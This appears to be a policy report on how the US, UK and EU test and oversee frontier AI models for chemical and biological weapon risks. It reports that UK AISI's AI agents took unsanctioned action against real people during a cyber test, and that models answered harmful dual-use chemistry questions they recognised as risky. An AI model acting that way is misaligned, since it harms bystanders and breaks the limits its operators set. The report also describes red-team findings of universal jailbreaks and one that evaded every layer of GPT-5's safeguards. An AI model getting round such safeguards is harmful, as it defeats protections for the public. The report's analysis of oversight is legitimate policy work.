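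The signatories lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder. Amazon did not sign, although its researchers had published a test covering all four kinds of weapon that July. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

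The accord is more specific than earlier pledges about supervision but weaker in addressing dangers. The 2023 commitments named radiological risks, but the accord's list includes neither radiological nor nuclear risks. Unlike the 2024 Seoul pledges, the accord sets no risk threshold and makes no promise about releasing models. Business Standard notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

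The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a biology filter blocks everything on the company's list, even if the list is far too short. Still, such an audit could have found that Anthropic's filters were off on its contractors' platforms.

The accord may also have more legal weight than its critics think. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it could compare a company's conduct with the company's signed public promise. But a duty to monitor biosecurity is so imprecise that it would be hard to prove a company had broken it.

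### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are the head of the FTC, a defence undersecretary and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter includes biosecurity among the Force's subjects and calls for a report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from excessive regulation. Democrats in Congress questioned whether the task force would lead to any enforceable protection.

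Clayton oversees the agencies that collect the intelligence Hersman and Nelson say companies lack, but the reported charter does not guarantee companies access to any of it.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter that day, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Adopting the charter started the 120-day period for its report, which is due by 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study's three subjects are cybersecurity, the control of models, and "biosecurity and dual-use applications". This gives biology a formal place in the administration's work on frontier models, which the June order did not. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are not listed separately, although "dual-use applications" could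 cover them.

According to a White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. However, the Force planned a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, will build the system, while Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord.

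That system could matter for weapons, because if one company quickly reported a jailbreak that got past its biological filters, officials could warn the others. But the government would be learning about failures, most of them after release, whereas Biden's order asked for test results, which can reveal a danger before anyone has used the model.

Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting, and that Clayton gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during testing. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office, similarly wants officials to be able to verify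 companies' claims for themselves, perhaps with auditors who report to company boards. Neither man can impose these measures, since the Force only makes recommendations.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as coordinating investigations and lawsuits, including those over misuse by foreign states and criminal groups. The task force will also advise on bills and on how to judge companies' compliance efforts. It might strengthen the response to crimes, but it leaves companies to decide how dangerous a model may be.

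### Deadlines for the accord

The Force met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set dates for their promises. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

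These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They also leave very little time for technical work. An auditor hired in late December could review documents by the end of January, but could hardly test biological safeguards seriously, because that would require virologists as well as accountants and security engineers.

The White House statement also described the controls more narrowly than the accord had. As quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the White House promised a roadmap by the end of December for controls that monitor models' "alignment" in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity", to ensure that the models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The statement left out chemical threats and the monitoring of capabilities, both of which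 the accord still covers. Read literally, the roadmap is about models that misbehave, so it would not cover a model that obeys a user's request for help with a pathogen. The wording may just be careless, but the companies will be drawing up their roadmaps from it.

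## The US government's testing centre

The US government tests whether new AI models can help with chemical and biological weapons, although Trump's June 2026 order deals only with cyberattacks. A small centre in the Commerce Department, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026, leads this work. Its staff can examine a model before its public release, often with the safeguards removed, but they cannot stop a company from selling it.

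### Two changes of name

The department founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of Biden's executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, and so suited an office meant to work out how to test AI models. But NIST does not regulate companies, so the institute depended on their goodwill from the start.

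Besides testing, the institute advised companies on managing risk. In January 2025 it released a second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of AI models, adding advice on chemical and biological risks. The guidelines were voluntary and set no danger level that applied to every company.

Trump revoked Biden's order that same month, but the institute survived. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing and research. The centre continued to test frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

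The centre changed its name for the second time in October 2026, after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In late November, the duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* included leading unclassified evaluations and focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples do not include radiological or nuclear weapons.

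A strict reading of "demonstrable" could push the centre towards hacking and away from biology, because hacking is much easier to demonstrate than AI help with a pathogen.

The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same office therefore looks for dangers in companies' products and defends those products abroad.

### What the companies agreed to

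The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Meta and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, were not among the five companies that had signed.

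NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let officials evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards, and do joint research with the developers. Companies "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

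The announcement does not specify who may end the agreements. They are voluntary, and no general federal law requires a developer to hand over a model, so a company could presumably withdraw. It could also stay in but deliver its next model too late for a useful test. As of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the centre itself had no permanent legal standing, and draft bills to give it one had not passed. The commerce secretary was able to rename the centre and rewrite its duties, so a secretary could probably close it too.

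The centre soon removed the announcement. White House officials had told it to do so while they finished the June order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The text is still available on a press-release service. Nobody reported that the agreements had ended, but companies had reason to wonder which part of the government they were dealing with.

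A bad result cannot by itself stop a release. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. A company warned of a serious problem before launch still has good reasons to fix it, because ignoring a government warning would be hard to explain afterwards. That pressure is weaker if the warning stays secret.

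Other officials can restrict a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer found that the decision came out of a contest between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to Trump, and that the centre's evaluations had little influence on it. Export controls would also be a poor response to most weapons risks, because dangerous Americans could still use the model.

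In a letter of 3 August, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a public framework set by law. They also cited OpenAI's decision to limit access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. Their main worry was that customers who fear sudden restrictions might turn to Chinese models. Unpredictability also matters for safety, because a company cannot prepare for a test if it does not know which result would lead the government to act.

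### How a test runs

No published report follows a chemical or biological test through every stage, but the centre's reports and the companies' accounts show most of them.

Testers first need access to the model. They want a version without its safeguards, because they can learn little about its capabilities if it refuses every dangerous question. They may also want the version with safeguards, to find out how easily someone could get past them. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

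The testers then choose tasks and other models for comparison. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude before release, according to UK AISI's list of publications. For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about ordinary research work, such as understanding laboratory protocols and handling DNA sequences, and compared the scores with those of earlier models. The companies received the findings before launch. The institutes published a report some weeks later, acknowledging that they had limited time and resources for the tests.

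This method is quick, and it is safe to describe in public. It shows whether a new model is better at biology than the last one, but not whether it gives a novice uplift, since no novices take part and the questions are not about weapons. A high score is best treated as a reason to run a more demanding test.

Tests of safeguards have had clearer results. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had let the American and British centres attack models with different levels of filtering, from none to full protection, and see how its classifiers scored each attempt. The testers found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. The outside finding changed Anthropic's product, but the company chose to invite the testers, made the repair and decided what to tell the public.

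Recent system cards contain less about the American centre. Transformer compared the cards for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and found that UK AISI was credited with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. The cards do not show whether CAISI found nothing new, its findings are classified, or the companies left them out.

Secrecy also makes the tests hard to run, because the government does not want a company to see questions based on secret knowledge of weapons, and the company does not want to expose its model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the centre began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

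### The TRAINS taskforce

NIST employs chemists and biologists, but it has never run a weapons programme or tracked people who want weapons. For that knowledge the centre relies on a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. The founding members came from four departments:

- Defense, including the National Security Agency
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
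- Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

Members of the taskforce contribute specialists, equipment and secure facilities. They develop tests together and can carry out joint red-teaming. According to the centre's May 2026 announcement, evaluators from across the government may take part in its evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The taskforce covers radiological and nuclear security as well as chemistry and biology, so its scope is wider than the centre's own list of examples.

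In principle, this narrows the knowledge gap between companies and governments that Hersman and Nelson described. A specialist from an Energy Department laboratory can recognise a dangerous answer that an AI company's chemist would miss.

It is hard to judge how much the taskforce adds in practice, because the centre's published reports do not show which member asked for a test, marked the answers or disagreed with the conclusion. NIST's current description of CAISI lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office among its partners, but not the health department, which knows most about pandemics. The list is not exhaustive, so the health experts may still be taking part.

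### DualChem, a test for chemistry

Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, published DualChem on 28 October 2026. It is the first test from a partnership with the centre that began in February 2025. FedScoop describes it in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. That choice fills a gap, since much of the public evidence on AI and weapons concerns biology.

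DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including how to design and make molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner.

Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They were typically right about 50% of the time, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error on the top score is

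1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.038,

or about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap between the best models and the typical one. The gap could also widen over a long task. If someone needed five correct answers in a row, and the answers were independent of one another, the best model would supply all five 14% of the time and a typical one 3%. Real questions are not independent and a user can ask again, so these figures only illustrate why a moderate difference in accuracy can matter.

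Scale also found that the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but her team found no such pattern.

A model can reasonably answer some dual-use questions, because much useful chemistry is dual-use and a model that refused all of it would be useless to students and industry. It is more worrying that the models' refusals were unrelated to risk. This suggests that developers cannot rely on a model alone to refuse dangerous questions and need separate filters, as Anthropic uses for biology. FedScoop does not make clear whether the models were tested with such filters on, which might have blocked some of the answers.

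Sehwag said the aim was to measure how much uplift a novice gets from a model. The reported results are narrower because they score models against an answer key, rather than comparing novices who have a model with novices who have a search engine. A model's accuracy roughly limits how much help it can give. Gupta and colleagues found in July that chemical attack plans could contain expert-level instruction without material uplift, so a 67% score alone should not count as evidence that a model is dangerous.

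Scale keeps the questions from AI developers so that nobody can train a model to pass. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. Independence is another concern, because Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025 and competes with the companies whose models Scale tests. DualChem gives officials a score but has no pass mark. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

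### Small, leaderless and mostly silent

Eleven days after DualChem appeared, the Associated Press reported that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The sum is the same as in early 2024, when the institute had no testing agreements. Active Site's trial of novices cost $1.9 million, so one such study a year would take almost a fifth of the budget. With so little money, the centre is bound to prefer question sets to laboratory work and to rely on partners such as Scale.

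The centre also had no permanent head. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, but the administration was in dispute with that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. A testing body needs staff who understand frontier models, and most such people have worked for a developer, so the government will have few good candidates if a past employer can disqualify them.

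In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's new order. Hindustan Times reports that the centre continued testing internally. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt in publication.

The centre published some of its work in 2026, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the case in reporting that it had stopped publishing its research. On 23 July it released a joint assessment with the British institute of a Chinese model's hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and updated it in August. In October it published guidance with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*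 (2026). The guidance advises companies to notify the government of incidents, but defines an incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. This definition would not cover a chatbot that helped a user with a nerve agent at the user's request.

Reports that would help outsiders judge CBRN risk have stopped appearing. The detailed public results on the biological abilities of American models date from 2024, and the models have improved greatly since.

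### Closer to the White House

Signs emerged in October that the centre was moving out of the Commerce Department's control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two unnamed former government officials told Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Both reports describe a shift towards White House control but leave its exact form unclear.

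Those who welcome the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The episode over Anthropic's models supports this view, because the people who had tested the technology had less say than people closer to the president. A White House official gave The Information a similar reason, blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Critics worry that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy, and that such important decisions need a public explanation.

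The evidence for secrecy is stronger than the evidence that industry is behind it. Security officials ordered the centre to stop publishing, while OpenAI was among the companies that wanted the centre to keep its power. But companies can benefit from the secrecy without having asked for it. The centre cannot block a release, so a public report is the strongest pressure it can apply by itself. If its findings go only to the White House, any action depends on the president's advisers, some of whom have warned that strict testing could slow the industry.

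The same concern applies to the external auditors whom companies must hire under the September accord. A company can limit an auditor's access or end the contract. A government tester does not depend on the company's fees and can draw on classified knowledge, so replacing government testing with private audits would lose both advantages, even if the auditors were excellent.

Around the start of November, the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement to settle a freedom of information lawsuit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came from Cairncross's office. Reuters says CAISSI has a role in the framework, but without the documents outsiders cannot tell how large that role is or whether it extends to chemical and biological weapons.

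Later in November, Cairncross was himself leaving his post. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* reports that the Defense Department's chief information officer will replace him. The article does not mention the testing centre, so it is unclear whether she will take over his part in running it.

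## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them, often before release. It gets about eight times as much government money as its US counterpart, CAISI, but has no more legal power. No British law requires a company to hand over a model, and the institute cannot delay or stop a launch.

### Money, staff and a place near the prime minister

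The government launched the institute in November 2023, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. By June 2026, UK AISI reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The annual budget would pay for more than 40 trials like Active Site's, but it also has to cover research on hacking, persuasion and models that might evade human control. Some staff used to work for the companies whose products they now test. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, mentions alumni of OpenAI and Google. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI.

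In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the science department that housed the institute and moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Ministers announced the change to Parliament. CAISSI was also moving closer to the centre of government that year, but through informal reporting lines.

The institute's ties to defence and security bodies became more prominent in February 2025, when the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, UK AISI would assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. It would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and set up a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.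 For chemical and biological weapons, the defence laboratory is probably the most valuable partner, because its scientists at Porton Down work on defences against both. UK AISI's public results do not show which tests the laboratory helped with.

The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that he hoped Claude could improve public services. British ministers therefore want to do business with a company whose models their institute tests.

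### Biology and chemistry: experts overtaken, novices helped on paper

Most of what the institute has disclosed about weapons-related science is in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents results from two years of testing more than 30 models.

One method uses two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 61%, which is 60% higher than the biologists' average. On questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, experts scored 44% in biology, while the best models scored about 83%, almost 90% higher. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts on questions that include photographs, such as one of a contaminated dish.

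The experts' low scores suggest that the questions cover more fields than one person can master. A model can outscore the average biologist on such a test and still be less accurate than a specialist on that specialist's own subject.

UK AISI also asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. Suppose that 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the AI group's would be 0.25 × 4.7 = 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of

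1.175 ÷ (1 + 1.175) ≈ 54%.

The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. Scientists checked the scoring system by carrying out some AI-written protocols in a laboratory, but other AI models did most of the scoring of models' protocols.

The evidence from the laboratory is weaker. The AI Security Institute stated that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and described no comparison group. The link between use and success may arise because keen or able participants asked more questions, and heavy users in the Active Site trial did no better at growing cells than light users. Until the institute releases its data, as it has said it hopes to, that trial remains the better evidence of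 what novices can do in the laboratory.

On 26 October 2026 the AI Security Institute published two further pieces of work on biology, both about biological design tools. One tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such a tool from limited published information. If they can, a developer gains little by vetting the original's users. The other found that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download worked well and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo the effect. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), co-written by UK AISI researchers, had more encouraging results for language models trained on filtered data, which withstood up to 10,000 steps of training intended to restore the missing knowledge.

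### What the institute keeps to itself

UK AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse. It also left out the names of the models in its Trends Report, which it intended to show general progress, not to compare developers. An outsider can learn that a model reached 61% in biology, but not who developed it or what safeguards it had.

The institute is more open about models' hacking abilities than about their biological ones. In 2026 it published separate hacking assessments of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its listed publications up to 26 October 2026 include no comparable assessment of a named model's biological abilities since its joint tests with the US in 2024.

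There is a reasonable case for treating the subjects differently. A bank that learns what a model can do to its software can repair the software, whereas the news that one chatbot is especially good at virology is useful to an attacker but not to most people. But anonymity also spares companies embarrassment, and an institute that tests by invitation has reason to be tactful. Anonymity would be less of a problem if Parliament could examine the findings in private. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July and had received no confirmation until that week.

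### Testing the safeguards

UK AISI's specialists also pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers from models with their safeguards on. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The AI Security Institute compared the effort an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. The expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness for the older model, and more than seven hours and a new method for the newer one. Seven hours of expert work would defeat most novices but would be little obstacle to a well-organised group. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may soon be a poor measure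 of security.

How well a model resisted attack depended on how much work the developer had put into its defences. The model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in a public competition covering many kinds of harmful request. Biology was among the best-defended subjects, and the testers usually found it much easier to get harmful answers on others. This is particularly worrying for chemical weapons, because companies know less about that risk and the institute did not report separate results for it.

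UK AISI assesses models partly against the developers' own risk thresholds. It can report that a model has reached a company's threshold, but it has no official British threshold to compare the model with, so the companies still decide how much risk is too much.

### GPT-5, from test to release

According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company gave the British and American testers early access to the model, and both evaluated its biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards. UK AISI also received prototypes of the safeguards and non-public information, including the design of OpenAI's monitoring system, the company's policy on biological content and the monitor's written reasoning.

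The British team found several ways to get past the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse. In most cases OpenAI's monitor still flagged the answers, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was patching that jailbreak, and that anyone developing it in ordinary use would have triggered enough alerts to lose their account.

OpenAI set the threshold, decided to treat the model as "High" in biology, and chose how to fix the vulnerability and when to launch. The card describes the patch as still in progress, so OpenAI apparently launched the model without waiting for it. That may have been a sound judgement, given the chance of catching an attacker along the way, but the people who found the vulnerability had no vote on whether OpenAI should release the model before finishing the patch.

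### When new models stopped arriving

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Less than three months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States. His staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

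The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their next models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed American official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, UK AISI had been getting early access to models only after American officials had reviewed them.

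Testing had resumed by 12 October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the testing included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The interruption was short, but no company had to break a contract or a law to cause it.

### Should access be compulsory?

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that there was no dedicated bill under Keir Starmer and no movement under Burnham. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list a bill either. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, citing the scale of the threat to human rights.

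Ministers have usually said that regulators should control AI where people use it. The minister Feryal Clark gave this answer in July 2025 when asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The approach works for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, because a financial regulator already supervises the bank. It works badly for weapons, because nobody supervises a person who questions a chatbot about pathogens at home, and the best chance to prevent harm comes earlier, when the developer chooses the safeguards.

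A better argument for the voluntary system is that it gives the institute more access than a law would. OpenAI showed UK AISI unfinished safeguards and internal documents for GPT-5. Lawmakers would struggle to list all such material in advance, and a company that feared a penalty might let its lawyers decide what to share. Britain is also a fairly small market, so a developer that disliked compulsory rules could launch elsewhere first. ITPro's *Reports* relays an August 2026 interview in which Narayan called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same. But he was willing to consider compulsory testing if it would help protect the public.

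Companies also have a legitimate worry about security. During a cyber test in 2026, UK AISI's AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and has since tightened its systems, but a law that forced developers to hand over models without safeguards would have to set standards for the tester as well.

The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. According to the report, developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applies its own threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept. A new regulator could then demand independent checks, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend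 a service. UK AISI would supply the evidence and stay separate from the regulator.

ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make the institute the regulator. The committee's plan would better protect the frank exchanges that helped with GPT-5, because the people who see a company's prototypes would not also have the power to punish it. This protection is limited, since developers would know that UK AISI's findings could reach the regulator. But a legal minimum would still let developers share more, and it would cover companies that prefer not to share voluntarily.

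A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have been only partly useful in September 2026 because it could not have overruled the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI might have had to choose between delaying their British launches and defying the US government. British customers would at least not have received a model before British testers did.

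In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The measures under consideration mainly concern cyberattacks and AI agents that act without permission, not dangerous advice to users.

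A Commons committee had proposed a milder remedy in 2024, when it asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. Wired-GOV reproduces the request. Naming developers would need no new law and would put some pressure on a reluctant company, though less on one that could say it was following instructions from Washington.

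## Laws that define catastrophic risk: the European Union and three US states

Unlike Britain, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and all four laws cover CBRN weapons. The EU's law doesn't specify an amount of harm, but the three states all define catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. Even so, companies write their own capability thresholds under all four laws.

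### CBRN risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general limit in Biden's order.

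The Act mentions CBRN weapons in a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the binding articles. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Commission gave "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of systemic risk.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups behind its Safety and Security chapter, published the chapter in July 2025 in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires signatories always to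 assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore cannot skip CBRN threats because it considers them unlikely or outside its field. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this an improvement on current practice, in which companies choose which risks to look for.

To assess the risk, a company writes scenarios of how its model could contribute to an attack, then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies with human participants and substitute tests for classified subjects. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough. If it decides the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

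### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Each signatory company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable. For CBRN risk, it must define measurable levels of capability, called systemic risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must state which safeguards each tier requires and explain why they keep the risk acceptable. It must also allow a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and users can get round safeguards. It may put the model on the market only if it has judged the risks acceptable by these criteria.

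This resembles the if-then commitments in companies' own safety frameworks. The Code likewise does not fix the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One developer could set its tier at a model that can guide an undergraduate, and another at a model that can replace a leading specialist, as long as each can defend its choice.

They must defend it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory gives the office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Before a model goes on the market, the company must also submit a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, and how the company decided to go ahead. The report includes all relevant test results and any available reports by outside evaluators. The company does not need the office's approval to launch.

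These reports should tell officials much more than a public system card. For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and produced. Five examples can reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. If the testers marked a fifth of the answers wrongly, the chance that at least one of the five would show it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

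If they marked 2% wrongly, the chance falls to about 10%. The office can ask for more examples, and would need to for any result close to a company's threshold.

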